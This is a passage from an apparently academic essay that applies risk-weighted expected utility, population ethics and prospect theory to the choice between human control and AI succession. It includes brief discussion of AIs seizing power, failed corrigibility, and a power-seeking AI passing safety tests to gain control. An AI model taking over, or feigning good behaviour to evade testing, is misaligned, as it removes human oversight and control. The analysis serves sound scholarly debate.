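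## Which future holds the bottom rank

Under REU, an outcome's weight depends on its probability and on the probability of a better outcome. For a person with $k=2$, an outcome with probability 0.1 has weight $1-0.9^2=0.19$ if it is the worst, because the chance of something better is 0.9. If it is the best, its weight is $0.1^2=0.01$. If the chances of something better and something worse are both 0.45, its weight is $0.55^2-0.45^2=0.10$, the same as its probability.

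A short formula covers every position when $k=2$. If an outcome has probability $p$ and there is a chance $q$ of something better, its weight is

$$(q+p)^2-q^2 = 2p\left(q+\tfrac{p}{2}\right)$$

The expression in brackets measures how far down the ranking an outcome's midpoint is, from 0 at the top to 1 at the bottom. An outcome centred halfway down has a weight equal to its probability. The weight is less than the probability for outcomes centred higher up and greater for those centred lower down, up to twice the probability.

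With other exponents, the multiplier for an unlikely outcome is roughly the slope of the risk function at that depth, $kx^{k-1}$. Easwaran argues that this slope is often simpler to work with than the risk function. For $k=3$, the slope reaches 1 at a depth of about 0.58, so only outcomes in roughly the bottom two-fifths of the order gain weight.

The slope at the very bottom is $k$, so a small probability of the worst outcome gets a weight of about $k$ times its size, and never more. The weighting shrinks a small probability of the best outcome by a much larger factor, which means that much of what looks like fear of the worst outcome is really a heavy discount on the best one. At $k=2$, a 2% chance gets a weight of 3.96% for the worst outcome and 0.04% for the best.

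### A model of the choice

Pettigrew applied the rule to human extinction, but no published work seems to apply it to AI succession. The model below is therefore illustrative, and it uses round numbers to make the effect of rank easy to see.

| Future | Value | Probability under human control | Probability under succession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 100 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Modest | 10 | 0.68 | 0 |
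| Empty | 0 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Suffering | −100 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

A very good AI-populated world counts as flourishing, a worthless one as empty and a terrible one as suffering, so AI-populated worlds have no separate row. Human control usually leads to a modest future, while succession mostly leads to a flourishing or an empty one. The expected utility is 24.8 for human control and 45 for succession, so a person with $k=1$ prefers succession by a wide margin.

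To find the REU, start from −100 and add the improvements:

$$REU(\text{human control}) = -100+100\times0.98^k+10\times0.88^k+90\times0.20^k$$

$$REU(\text{succession}) = -100+100\times0.95^k+100\times0.50^k$$

At $k=2$, succession is worth more than human control, 15.3 to 7.4. At $k=3$, human control is worth more, 1.7 to −1.8. The weights of the four futures explain the reversal.

| Future | Human control, k = 2 | Human control, k = 3 | Succession, k = 2 | Succession, k = 3 |
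|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 0.0400 | 0.0080 | 0.2500 | 0.1250 |
| Modest | 0.7344 | 0.6735 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty | 0.1860 | 0.2597 | 0.6525 | 0.7324 |
| Suffering | 0.0396 | 0.0588 | 0.0975 | 0.1426 |
| **REU** | **7.4** | **1.7** | **15.3** | **−1.8** |

Succession drops 17 points when $k$ rises from 2 to 3. Of these, 12.5 are lost because the weight of flourishing halves, and 4.5 because suffering weighs more. Human control drops less than 6 points. Its main strength is the modest future, which has a value of only 10 but which a cautious person can nearly count on getting. That future takes up most of the ranking between the extremes and keeps almost all of its weight.

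### Changing what comes last

Now suppose that a person thinks astronomical suffering is impossible, and that the worst that can happen is an empty world. Moving the suffering probabilities into the empty world gives human control a 0.12 chance of ending there and succession a 0.50 chance. The worst value is now 0, so the calculation starts from 0:

$$REU(\text{human control}) = 10\times0.88^k+90\times0.20^k$$

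$$REU(\text{succession}) = 100\times0.50^k$$

With the suffering removed, succession wins at both exponents, by 25 to 11.3 at $k=2$ and by 12.5 to 7.5 at $k=3$. Removing it helps succession more because succession had the larger chance of suffering. At $k=1$, the removal adds 5 points to succession and 2 to human control. At $k=3$, it adds 14.3 and 5.9, which is enough to reverse the verdict.

The person can also keep the suffering world at the bottom but change their mind about which option is likelier to lead there. Swapping the two probabilities gives human control a 0.05 chance of suffering and succession a 0.02 chance. Each column still adds up to 1 if the chance of an empty world falls to 0.07 under human control and rises to 0.48 under succession. Succession then wins by 21.0 to 1.6 at $k=2$ and by 6.6 to −6.7 at $k=3$.

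It also wins at every other exponent. Its lead over human control is

$$100\,(0.98^k-0.95^k)+\left[100\times0.50^k-10\times0.88^k-90\times0.20^k\right]$$

The first part comes from succession's smaller chance of suffering and is always positive. The bracketed part is succession's lead in the version where the empty world came last, and it stays positive until $k$ is a little above 4, so the total lead is positive up to that point. The total is also positive from $k=3$ upwards, because the first part is then larger than $10\times0.88^k$ (8.4 against 6.8 at $k=3$, and the ratio grows with $k$), and $100\times0.50^k$ is always larger than $90\times0.20^k$. These two ranges overlap, so succession leads at every exponent.

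Shifting three percentage points of suffering from one option to the other has therefore removed the flip. No amount of caution now leads to human control, although enough caution did in the original model.

### Why enough caution favours the option less likely to end worst

The pattern holds generally. Suppose options A and B have the same worst outcome, of value $w$. A leads to it with probability $a$ and B with a larger probability $b$. Let $m$ be A's next-worst possible value and $M$ be B's best possible value.

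A has a chance of $1-a$ of being worth at least $m$, so

$$REU(A)\ \ge\ w+(1-a)^k(m-w)$$

B is worth at most $M$ when it avoids the worst outcome, so

$$REU(B)\ \le\ w+(1-b)^k(M-w)$$

A is therefore certain to be ahead once

$$\left(\frac{1-a}{1-b}\right)^k > \frac{M-w}{m-w}$$

The right-hand side is fixed and the fraction on the left is greater than 1, so raising that fraction to a large enough power makes it exceed the right-hand side. When both options share the same worst outcome, a large enough $k$ therefore always favours the option less likely to produce it, however good the other option's best outcome is.

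The inequality is sufficient for human control to win, but the verdict can flip at a lower $k$. In the running model, the inequality holds once $k$ exceeds about 22, although human control is already ahead at $k=3$. The bound is this loose because it assumes that succession is certain to flourish whenever it avoids suffering, and it counts no outcome under human control as better than an empty world.

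The result also explains the version without suffering, where the worst outcome under both options is an empty world. That outcome is less likely under human control (0.12 against 0.50), so enough caution still leads to human control, but only with $k$ above 4.

As $k$ grows, the REU of any option falls towards the value of its worst outcome. In the limit this resembles maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. But under maximin the two options in the running model tie, since either could end in a suffering world, while REU with a large finite $k$ still distinguishes a 2% chance from a 5% chance. According to Easwaran, Buchak recognised that one could treat maximin as an extreme form of sensitivity to risk, but saw that this would mean giving up part of the reasoning behind REU. On that reasoning, improving any possible outcome should make an option at least a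 little better.

A person can reach a similar verdict without a risk function. The philosopher Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, starts from the ethics of imposing risks on others. It seems right to drive a badly injured person to hospital slightly too fast, even though this endangers pedestrians a little, but not to drive that way to make someone else's pleasure more intense. Knutsson calls the second kind of gain, which reduces nothing bad, a "pure benefit", and finds it especially hard to justify exposing people to extreme suffering for such a benefit without their consent.

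Knutsson concludes that attempts to prevent extinction or create positive value should generally avoid raising the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. In the running model, this principle counts against succession, which makes flourishing more likely but also raises the chance of suffering by three percentage points. If the probabilities were swapped, it would count against human control. The principle therefore gives the same verdict as a very large $k$ in both cases, though for a different reason. Knutsson objects to making some beings bear a risk for the sake of others, and that objection would remain even if everyone involved maximised expected utility.

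### Outcomes that both options share

Some disasters may be equally likely whoever is in control. Suppose hostile aliens might fill our part of the universe with suffering, and neither humans nor AIs could do anything about it. It seems that this possibility shouldn't affect the choice between them, and with a power risk function it doesn't, provided that neither option could produce anything worse.

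Let $s$ be the probability of the shared worst outcome, with value $w$. For any better outcome, the chance of getting at least that much is $1-s$ times what it would be if the disaster were ruled out. A power function lets that factor come outside, because $((1-s)x)^k=(1-s)^kx^k$. The REU of each option is therefore

$$REU = w+(1-s)^k\,(REU^*-w)$$

where $REU^*$ is the option's value if the disaster does not happen. Both options have the same $w$ and the same $(1-s)^k$, so the option with the higher $REU^*$ also has the higher REU. The ranking stays the same however likely the disaster is, short of certainty, and however terrible.

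This simplifies the running model. Both options have at least a 2% chance of suffering. Removing that 2% from each and rescaling the rest leaves human control with no chance of suffering and succession with a chance of $0.03/0.98$, or about 3.1%. At $k=3$, human control has a value of 8.0 and succession 4.4, so human control still ranks higher. The verdict depends on how much likelier one option makes a suffering world, relative to the chance of avoiding it, so no one needs to know the whole risk.

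A shared best outcome doesn't cancel this way. At $k=2$, a modest future for certain is worth 10, while a gamble with a 30% chance of flourishing and a 70% chance of an empty world is worth $0.3^2\times100=9$. Now suppose both options carry the same 20% chance of suffering, or the same 20% chance of flourishing, with the original option filling the remaining 80%.

| What both options share | Modest future | Gamble | Preferred |
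|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 9 | Modest future |
| A 20% chance of suffering | −29.6 | −30.2 | Modest future |
| A 20% chance of flourishing | 13.6 | 19.4 | Gamble |

The shared 20% chance of flourishing occupies the top fifth of the ranking. The gamble adds its own chance of flourishing, now 24%, which raises the total to 44%. At $k=2$ this increases the weight of flourishing by $0.44^2-0.20^2\approx0.15$. Without the shared chance, the same 24% would have a weight of only $0.24^2\approx0.06$. So a person who already has some chance of the best future is more willing to gamble for a higher chance of it, with the same attitude to risk.

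The calculation therefore has to include any chance of flourishing that human control and succession share, because leaving it out as irrelevant could lead to the wrong answer.

Diecidue, Schmidt and Zank (2008) proved in *Parametric Weighting Functions* that, under a rank-dependent rule, a shared disaster cancels for every pair of options only if the risk function is a power function. For a shared best outcome to cancel, the function must have the form $1-(1-x)^b$. Only the straight line has both forms, and it gives expected utility.

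There is some evidence that people's choices lack the property. Diecidue and colleagues describe a pair of choices that Allais also devised. Most people prefer a certain \$1 million to an 80% chance of \$5 million, but most also prefer a 4% chance of \$5 million to a 5% chance of \$1 million. The second choice differs from the first only in mixing a 95% chance of winning nothing into both options, so anyone with a power function would have to choose the same way both times.

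This means that a cautious person with a risk function other than the power function cannot simply drop the aliens from the calculation. The power function can still be rational, since a person may decide on reflection that a shared disaster ought to be irrelevant.

### When the worst case is a lost future

A model can produce a strong recommendation because it leaves out the outcome that would have ranked last. Laura Duffy's model in Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* shows how this can happen. Duffy compared the good done by donations to causes such as malaria prevention, animal welfare and the prevention of existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term prospects).

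For the REU calculations, Duffy built eight states of the world from three yes-or-no questions: whether egg-laying hens are sentient and suffering immensely, whether shrimp are, and whether an existential catastrophe destroys the value of the future. In the worst state, all three answers are yes. No state contains future suffering on an astronomical scale, though Duffy suggests that later versions could add it.

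In such a model, preventing an existential catastrophe moves probability away from the bad end of the order. Rethink Priorities accordingly writes, in its introduction to the report's series, that aversion to bad outcomes makes work against existential risk more attractive. Duffy's figures give that claim only limited support. With no risk aversion, a risky project with long-lasting effects on existential risk scored 5 and campaigns for cage-free hens scored 3, on a scale where each point is a factor of ten. With moderate risk aversion under REU, the project's lead narrowed to 4 against 3. Duffy explains that hens probably suffer so much that a person who wants to avoid the worst states has extra reason to help them too.

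Pettigrew uses the same rule but ranks a long miserable future below extinction, and assumes that preventing extinction makes every other future proportionally more likely. Preventing extinction then makes the worst future more likely, so even a moderately cautious person may prefer to hasten extinction. Duffy and Pettigrew differ in many details, including their purposes and their probabilities, but the difference in which future they rank last can by itself reverse the effect of caution. Caution is a reason to prevent extinction if extinction ranks last, but it can be a reason not to if something worse could happen to a humanity that survives.

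The same omission favours AI succession. The version of the running model that ranks an empty world last contains no suffering, and succession wins at $k=2$ and $k=3$. Adding suffering reverses the verdict at $k=3$.

Anyone who adapts a model like Duffy's must also decide whether a thriving AI civilisation counts as a lost future. If every kind of AI rule counts as lost, and nothing is worse than a lost future, succession is certain to produce the worst outcome and human control wins at every $k$. The risk function then has no effect on the verdict, which follows from the assumption that nothing AIs experience or achieve could matter.

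### Which option is likelier to end in vast suffering

The running model assumes that succession is more likely than human control to create a suffering world. Swapping the two probabilities reversed the verdict for cautious people, so the assumption needs a defence.

Researchers who study this danger call it a risk of astronomical suffering, or s-risk. Knutsson quotes a definition that requires severe suffering, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. This covers more than the running model's suffering worlds, because it also includes worlds with a great many happy lives. Such a world might still be better than an empty one. An estimate of s-risk is therefore too high to use as the probability of a suffering world, unless one thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for suffering on that scale.

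Some of the risk factors that Knutsson lists apply whether humans use powerful AI tools or AIs act for themselves. They include advanced technology, the settlement of space and a lack of effort to prevent the worst outcomes. Knutsson adds the ability to create vast numbers of new beings, since misery can spread much further if the number of victims isn't fixed. Any large difference between the two options therefore has to come from who is in charge and what they want.

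#### Cruel rulers

Human control may have the heavier suffering tail, meaning the greater chance of the most terrible outcomes, and the best reason to think so is that humans can want others to suffer. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) compares an AI that seizes power with a person or small group who uses AI to do so. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, while developers try to reward AIs for good behaviour and can watch them much more closely. An AI with strange goals would have no obvious motive for sadism or revenge, but a human who takes over the world may have motives for both, especially as the people most willing to try are likely to be unusually ruthless and self-obsessed.

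Forethought also worries that a human ruler might be incompetent, handling threats badly or making a disastrous commitment where a much more intelligent AI would see the danger. But a ruler who has powerful AI can ask it for advice, so this concern applies mainly to rulers who ignore good advice, as perhaps many dictators would.

We have reason to expect less cruelty than the history of dictators suggests. Forethought notes that people often behave badly because they gain something by it. A ruler with total security and unlimited wealth would gain little by mistreating anyone. But that would not restrain a sadist, and a single sadist with enough power could create the kind of world that belongs at the bottom of the ranking.

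The larger difficulty is that human takeover is only one form of continued human control. Suppose a tenth of human-controlled futures fall to a single ruler or a small group, and suffering worlds arise in no other way. A fifth of those takeovers would then have to end in a suffering world to give the running model's 2%, and half of them to give 5%. So even if a human dictator is more dangerous than an AI one, human control as a whole may be safer, provided most human futures have no dictator.

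#### Strange or indifferent AIs

The case against AI starts from uncertainty about what future AIs will want. Forethought expects AI values to be better than human values on average, by human standards, but also more varied. An AI that seizes power probably comes from the worse part of that range, for much the same reason Greenblatt gives. If the range is wide enough, AIs that take over could have worse values than humans who do, even though the average AI has better values than the average human.

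Forethought thinks this argument is weaker than it looks. A takeover mainly shows that developers failed to make the AI corrigible, which means willing to accept correction and stay under human control. They could fail at that and still give it fairly decent goals. In what it describes as a rough research note, Forethought leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover.

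Even if AI values do vary more, succession need not have the heavier suffering tail, because most strange goals involve no wish to hurt anybody. Forethought also considers AIs that learn mainly from automated tasks and come to care about steady progress or efficient use of resources. Such AIs might waste much of the future, which would make an empty world more likely. In the running model, an empty world is worth 0 and a suffering world −100, so a cautious person has to distinguish them. Evidence that AIs may care about the wrong things mostly bears on the chance of an empty world.

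An AI that cares only about output can still cause suffering among artificial workers. Humans might build such workers too, but when power is widely shared, people who object to a cruel practice have some chance of ending it. Under an indifferent AI, there may be nobody left with both the power and the wish to do so. This seems the best argument for giving succession the heavier tail, though it holds only if those workers can suffer.

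Conflict could add to the danger under either option. Knutsson includes ideas that favour revenge or carrying out threats among the likely risk factors, and humans have a long history of both. An AI might have no desire for revenge but still carry out a threat to make its later threats believable, if it faced rivals it could not overpower. Greater intelligence might help AIs avoid such fights, as Forethought expects, but it would also make their threats more dangerous if a fight did break out.

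The chance of a suffering world also depends on how succession comes about. Most of Forethought's argument concerns AIs that seize power, but humans who hand over control deliberately could first test the AI for years and refuse if it showed any sign of cruelty or indifference. Testing would probably reduce the chance of a suffering world, though nobody knows by how much, since a power-seeking AI would have good reason to pass. Setting that chance at 2% under human control and 5% under succession is therefore defensible if an AI takes over against human wishes, but much less so if humans chose it carefully. A very cautious person's verdict depends on which of the two chances is larger, and the arguments so far don't establish that for either route.

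## Where value zero sits

In the running model, the empty world has value 0, the modest future 10 and the suffering world −100. "Zero" can mean three things here. The numerical zero is the point labelled 0 on the scale, like 0 °C on a thermometer. The neutral level is the welfare at which adding a life makes a world neither better nor worse. The reference point is the situation from which a person counts gains and losses. Moving the numerical zero never changes a verdict under REU, but moving the neutral level can change a future's ranking from best to worst. REU has no reference point, though several rival rules do.

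### Why the numerical zero does not matter

Suppose somebody replaces every utility $u_i$ with $au_i+b$, where $a$ is positive. The outcomes stay in the same order, so the chance of getting at least as much as each outcome stays the same, and so does its weight $w_i$. The weights add up to 1, because each is a difference between neighbouring values of $r$, and the sum collapses to $r(1)-r(0)=1$. The new value of the option is therefore

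$$\sum_i w_i(au_i+b)=a\sum_i w_iu_i+b\sum_i w_i=a\,REU+b$$

Both options change in the same way, so whichever had the higher REU still has it. At $k=3$, for example, human control is worth 1.7 in the running model and succession is worth −1.8. Adding 100 to the value of every future raises these to 101.7 and 98.2. The suffering world is now worth 0 and no future has a negative value, but human control still leads by 3.5.

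Choices between gambles cannot reveal a numerical zero either. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Buchak proves that a person whose preferences meet certain conditions has exactly one risk function, while their utilities are fixed only up to a change of $a$ and $b$. So $k$, unlike the 0 on the scale, describes something about the person. The claim that "a flourishing future is ten times as good as a modest one" therefore has no meaning until someone specifies the zero point from which both are measured. In the running model, that point is the empty world.

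The proof does not cover negative $a$, which reverses the order of the futures. A person who scored futures by how bad they were, and applied a convex $r$ to the chance of at least that much badness, would give the worst outcomes too little weight instead of too much.

The constant $b$ also has to be certain. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, compares a sure gain of 2 with an even chance of gaining 1 or 4. At $k=2$ the sure gain is better, by 2 to 1.75. But the gamble is better, by 5.57 to 5.40, if either gain is added to background welfare that nobody can affect or observe, which is 0, 5 or 10 with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The total is then already so uncertain that the gamble adds little to the risk.

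### Why the neutral level does

Adding a constant to the value of every world leaves the verdicts unchanged, but adding a constant to the value of every life can change them, because worlds contain different numbers of lives. If each life is worth 1 more than we thought, a world of ten billion lives gains $10^{10}$, a world of $10^{20}$ lives gains $10^{20}$, and an empty world gains nothing.

Critical-level utilitarianism makes the neutral level explicit. If $x_i$ is the lifetime welfare of individual $i$ and $c$ is the critical level, the value of a world is

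$$V=\sum_i (x_i-c)$$

A lifetime welfare of 0 separates lives that are worth living for the person who has them from lives that are not. Total utilitarianism sets $c$ at 0. Other versions set $c$ higher, so a life can be worth living and still make the world worse.

Take a world of $10^{10}$ humans and another of $10^{20}$ AIs, where every life has a welfare of 5.

| Critical level | Human world | AI world | Order from best to worst |
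|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10²⁰ | AI, human, empty |
| 4 | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ | AI, human, empty |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | All three tie |
| 8 | −3 × 10¹⁰ | −3 × 10²⁰ | Empty, human, AI |

Raising $c$ from 0 to 8 takes the AI world from the best of the three to far below the empty world, although the AIs' lives are unchanged. It falls so far because its size magnifies whatever value its lives have. For a cautious person, this change is about as large as possible, because the outcome that had the least weight relative to its probability now has the most.

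The number of lives also matters, and it may be unclear how to count AI lives. The economist Robin Hanson has imagined an economy of copied human brains in which "spurs", copies that exist for minutes or hours, do most of the work. Mogensen finds it plausible that such a short life would fall below any critical level high enough to be worth adopting. Suppose the critical level $c$ is 8 and one AI has a long life with a welfare of 1,000. That life adds 992 to the value of the world. If the same experiences were divided among a thousand separate copies, each with a welfare of 1, the copies would together subtract 7,000.

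### A modest future that is worse than nothing

The same problem affects human control, because the modest future may contain a lot of lives that are only fairly good. Suppose these lives fall slightly below the neutral level, so that the modest future is worth −10 instead of +10, and hold the other values fixed for simplicity. At $k=3$,

$$REU(\text{human control})=-100+90\times0.98^3+10\times0.30^3+100\times0.20^3=-14.2$$

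Human control drops from 1.7 to −14.2. Succession has no chance of a modest future, so it stays at −1.8 and now wins.

The drop of nearly 16 points happens in two stages. As the modest future declines from +10 to 0, its weight is 0.67, so human control loses 6.7 points. Below 0, the modest future ranks below the empty world and its weight rises to 0.91, so human control loses another 9.1 points over the next 10 points of decline. Because the modest future is almost guaranteed under human control, a cautious person has a reason to choose human control when that future is better than nothing and to avoid it when that future is worse.

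In reality, a higher neutral level would lower the value of every populated world. If the flourishing, modest and suffering futures all had the same number of lives, each would lose 20 points, and succession would still score higher, at −7.1 against −15.6. But if flourishing under succession meant vast numbers of short AI lives, that future could lose far more than 20 points, and succession could become the worse option again.

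### Where to put the critical level

The usual objection to setting $c$ at 0 is that it implies what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion: for any population of excellent lives, a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better. Parfit pictured such lives as containing nothing but muzak and potatoes. AI makes populations that large easier to imagine. Ten billion humans with a welfare of 1,000 each have a total of $10^{13}$, while $10^{20}$ faintly contented programs with a welfare of 0.001 each have $10^{17}$, so a total utilitarian has to prefer the programs.

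A positive critical level avoids this, and it also favours long lives over fragmented ones. One life with a welfare of 10 is better than two with a welfare of 5, because $c$ is subtracted once instead of twice. But a positive level has its own repugnant conclusion, that creating a few miserable people can be better than creating more people who are glad to be alive. With $c=8$, adding two people with a welfare of −5 changes the value of the world by −26, while adding ten people with a welfare of 5 changes it by −30.

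Mogensen adds that most animals' welfare is probably below a critical level high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion, even if their lives are worth living. In that case, the destruction of wildlife would hardly count against humanity.

Charles Blackorby and two co-authors proposed a lower level for species whose members have little sense of their own past and future, and a level of 0 for those that live only in the present. As Mogensen points out, this brings back the repugnant conclusion, since enough ants with lives barely worth living would be better than any human population. The same would be true of AIs without lasting memories. Anyone who denies that enough faintly contented AIs of this kind would be better than a human civilisation has to apply a positive level to them too, and accept that creating them is bad.

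Another way out is to stop measuring welfare with a single number. Teruji Thomas and Jacob Nebel have revived the idea of giving each life two scores, one for higher goods such as understanding or love and one for simple pleasures. The simple pleasures count only when the higher goods tie, so no number of contented programs could outweigh one good human life unless the programs had higher goods too. The simplest form of this view becomes extreme under uncertainty, because the slightest advantage in expected higher goods would outweigh any amount of simple pleasure or pain.

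Average utilitarians compare worlds by their average welfare, so the two worlds in the table tie if nobody else exists. But the average has to include everyone who ever lives, and most of them so far have been wild animals. If those animals' lives were bad on average, adding AIs with slightly less bad lives would raise the average and count as an improvement. Parfit described a similar case, in which people in a kind of hell have children who suffer a little less than they do, and thought it refuted the view.

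#### Lives that are neither good nor bad to add

Many people think that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is neither good nor bad. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. It seems to favour an empty world, because a long future will contain some miserable people and the happy ones add no value.

Mogensen argues that this doesn't follow, using a case adapted from the philosopher John Broome:

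- In the first world, Afryea exists alone with a welfare of 5.
- In the second, Afryea has 5 and Beom-seok has 1.
- In the third, both have 4.

The third world is better than the second, because the same two people share a larger total equally. The second is no worse than the first, because it only adds a life worth living. So the third is no worse than the first, even though Afryea is worse off and the only other change, the added life, was supposed to be neutral. If adding happy lives can cancel a loss, it may also cancel the harm of the miserable lives in a long future. By similar reasoning it can cancel gains, so the asymmetry does not make it easy to argue that survival is better than extinction.

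REU needs outcomes ordered from worst to best, and this view does not fully order them. Adding a happy life cannot be exactly as good as adding nobody. If it were, adding Beom-seok with a welfare of 5 and adding him with a welfare of 6 would be equally good, although the second is better for him and worse for no one. So on this view, a world with an added happy life must be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to the world without it. Anyone who holds the view must make it more definite before they can apply REU.

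#### Being unsure about the level

A person who is unsure about $c$ can average over the possibilities. If they have confidence $p$ in total utilitarianism and $1-p$ in some critical level $c$, they will act roughly as if the critical level were $(1-p)c$. Mogensen knows of no plausible theory that sets a negative level, leaving aside views like average utilitarianism, so the uncertainty raises the neutral level.

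In the example with $c=8$, a person who averages across the two theories ranks the AI world above the empty one if they have more than 37.5% confidence in total utilitarianism. Someone who instead applies $k=2$ across the theories needs more than about 61%, since $-3+8p^2$ must be positive. Both calculations assume that welfare is in the same units under both theories and that an empty world is worth 0 under each.

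### Whether suffering outweighs happiness

Negative utilitarians rank worlds only by how much suffering they contain. An empty world has none, so no world ranks above it, and a flourishing future with a single headache ranks below it. The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that such a view would favour painlessly killing everyone. Mogensen notes that "everyone" would have to mean every being that can suffer, since animals might go on suffering after humans had gone. On this view, the ideal successor to humanity would be an AI that felt nothing and left no sentient animals behind. Few philosophers now take the view seriously, but many accept weaker asymmetries.

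David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm, because the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Mogensen replies by comparing two lives. One has a mild pleasure of 1 in each of two periods and no pain. The other has a pleasure of 5 and then a pain of −1. Benatar concedes that a life without pain is no worse than never existing. The second life seems better than the painless one, so it should be no worse than never existing either. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would have to deny that a pain can ever be worth accepting for greater happiness later.

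Prioritarians think that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. They apply a function $f$ to each life's welfare, with $f(0)=0$ and a slope that falls as welfare rises, and add up the results. With $f(x)=1-e^{-x/10}$, for example, a life at +10 adds 0.63 and a life at −10 subtracts 1.72, so a world with equal numbers of both is worse than an empty one, although its total welfare is 0. A prioritarian can also use a separate risk function $r$, which gives extra weight to the worst worlds that might come about, whereas $f$ gives priority to the people who are worst off in a given world.

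Giving extra weight to suffering can favor succession, even though succession is more likely to lead to a suffering world. Suppose suffering counts double in the running model, which moves the suffering world from −100 to −200. If no other future contains suffering, human control's lead at $k=3$ grows from 3.5 points to almost 12, at −4.2 against −16.0. But perhaps the modest future was worth 10 because it had 30 units of happiness and 20 of suffering. Doubling the suffering makes it worth $30-40=-10$, and human control falls to −20.1. Succession then wins because human control is so likely to produce the modest future, which now has negative value.

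The result would change if the AIs' flourishing future also contained suffering. So anyone who weights suffering more heavily has to apply that weight inside every future, including those they consider good.

### Gains and losses

The values used so far have been for whole worlds. In *prospect theory*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually the status quo. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe one of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, in which a disease was expected to kill 600 people. When the choice was between saving 200 for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% of participants took the certain option. When the same programmes were described as 400 certain deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, 78% took the gamble.

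Tversky and Kahneman's later version, *cumulative prospect theory*, is rank-dependent like REU, but it weights gains and losses separately. It ranks gains by the chance of gaining at least that much and losses by the chance of losing at least that much:

$$\begin{aligned}V={}&\sum_{\text{gains}}\big[r^+(P(\text{at least }x_i))-r^+(P(\text{more than }x_i))\big]\,v(x_i)\\&+\sum_{\text{losses}}\big[r^-(P(\text{at most }x_i))-r^-(P(\text{less than }x_i))\big]\,v(x_i)\end{aligned}$$

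Here $x_i$ is a change from the reference point, $v$ is the value a person places on that change, and $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the weighting functions for gains and losses. People typically overweight unlikely extreme outcomes, both the best and the worst.

A simplified version, in which both functions square the probability and $v(x)=x$, shows why the reference point matters. The choice is between a future worth 50 for certain and an even chance of a flourishing future worth 100 or an empty one worth 0. Measured from the empty world, everything is a gain, and the sure future ranks higher because it is worth 50 and the gamble is worth $0.25\times100=25$. Measured from the flourishing future, everything is a loss, and the gamble ranks higher because it is worth $0.25\times(-100)=-25$ and the sure future is worth −50. REU at $k=2$ ranks the sure future higher from both reference points, by 50 to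 25 and by −50 to −75.

Cumulative prospect theory may therefore help predict how people will react to AI succession. Someone who thinks a glorious future is humanity's birthright could see a modest one as a loss, and gamble on AI to avoid it. But the futures are the same however people describe them, so the theory is a poor guide to which one they should choose.

### Weighting outcomes by how bad they are

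In *weighted-linear utility*, an outcome's weight depends on how good or bad it is, whatever its rank. If $g$ is the function that sets the weights, the value of an option is

$$WLU=\frac{\sum_i p_i\,g(u_i)\,u_i}{\sum_i p_i\,g(u_i)}$$

For a cautious person, $g$ decreases as outcomes improve. A suffering world then has the same weight per unit of probability, relative to an empty one, whether or not something even worse could happen. Under REU, adding a worse possibility would move both worlds up the ranking and reduce their weights.

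Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, defend this rule partly because REU violates a principle called Betweenness. According to this principle, if you are indifferent between two options, you should also be indifferent to letting chance pick one of them. Suppose $k=2$. A future worth 9 for certain and a 30% chance of a future worth 100, with an empty world otherwise, both have an REU of 9. A coin flip between them has an REU of only

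$$9\times0.65^2+91\times0.15^2\approx5.9$$

So a person who thought human control and succession were equally good might strongly object to deciding between them by lot. Weighted-linear utility avoids this. If two options each have a value of $v$, the numerator is $v$ times the denominator for each, and the same is true of any mixture of them, so the mixture also has a value of $v$. A defender of REU can reply that the coin flip removes the guarantee of 9, and that a cautious person has good reason to object to that.

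The position of zero matters under this rule too. For amounts of money, Williamson and Bottomley use $g(x)=1/(1+\sqrt[4]{x})$ as an example. Applied to the value of futures, this function gives a value of 9.3 to a gamble with a 30% chance of flourishing and a 70% chance of an empty world, so a certain modest future worth 10 is better. Adding 1,000 to every outcome makes the gamble worth about 1,030 and the modest future 1,010, so the gamble wins. The gaps between the futures are the same, but $g$ is nearly flat at such high values. Keeping the original choice would require shifting $g$ along with the scale. Suffering worlds with negative values would also require a different $g$, because negative numbers have no real fourth root.

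The units matter as well. If every value is multiplied by 100, the gamble is worth 375 and the modest future 1,000, so the gamble goes from nearly as good as the modest future to much worse. Williamson and Bottomley want a rule that can respond to stakes in this way, because they think a person may reasonably treat a bet of loose change differently from a bet of millions. But anyone who applies the rule to AI succession has to say how large the stakes are in absolute terms, while REU requires only the relative sizes of the gaps between futures.

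### Taking human control as the baseline

Some people care less about how good the world is than about the difference their own choice makes to it. Rethink Priorities calls one version of this "difference-making risk-weighted expected utility". It works like REU, except that it ranks changes from a baseline instead of whole worlds. Suppose a person would choose a chance of saving 1,000 people over saving 10 for certain only if that chance were at least 3%. With a power risk function, this corresponds to a $k$ of about 1.3. Duffy finds that, on the difference-making version, such a person would not donate to any of the projects considered for reducing existential risk, because the chance of achieving nothing or doing harm gets too much weight.

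For AI succession, the obvious baseline is continued human control. To find how the two options differ in value, we need to know what each would lead to in the same circumstances, which the running model does not specify. Suppose luck affects both options alike, so the circumstances that are worst for one are also worst for the other.

| Probability | Under human control | Under succession | Difference succession makes |
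|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Suffering | Suffering | 0 |
| 0.03 | Empty | Suffering | −100 |
| 0.07 | Empty | Empty | 0 |
| 0.38 | Modest | Empty | −10 |
| 0.30 | Modest | Flourishing | +90 |
| 0.20 | Flourishing | Flourishing | 0 |

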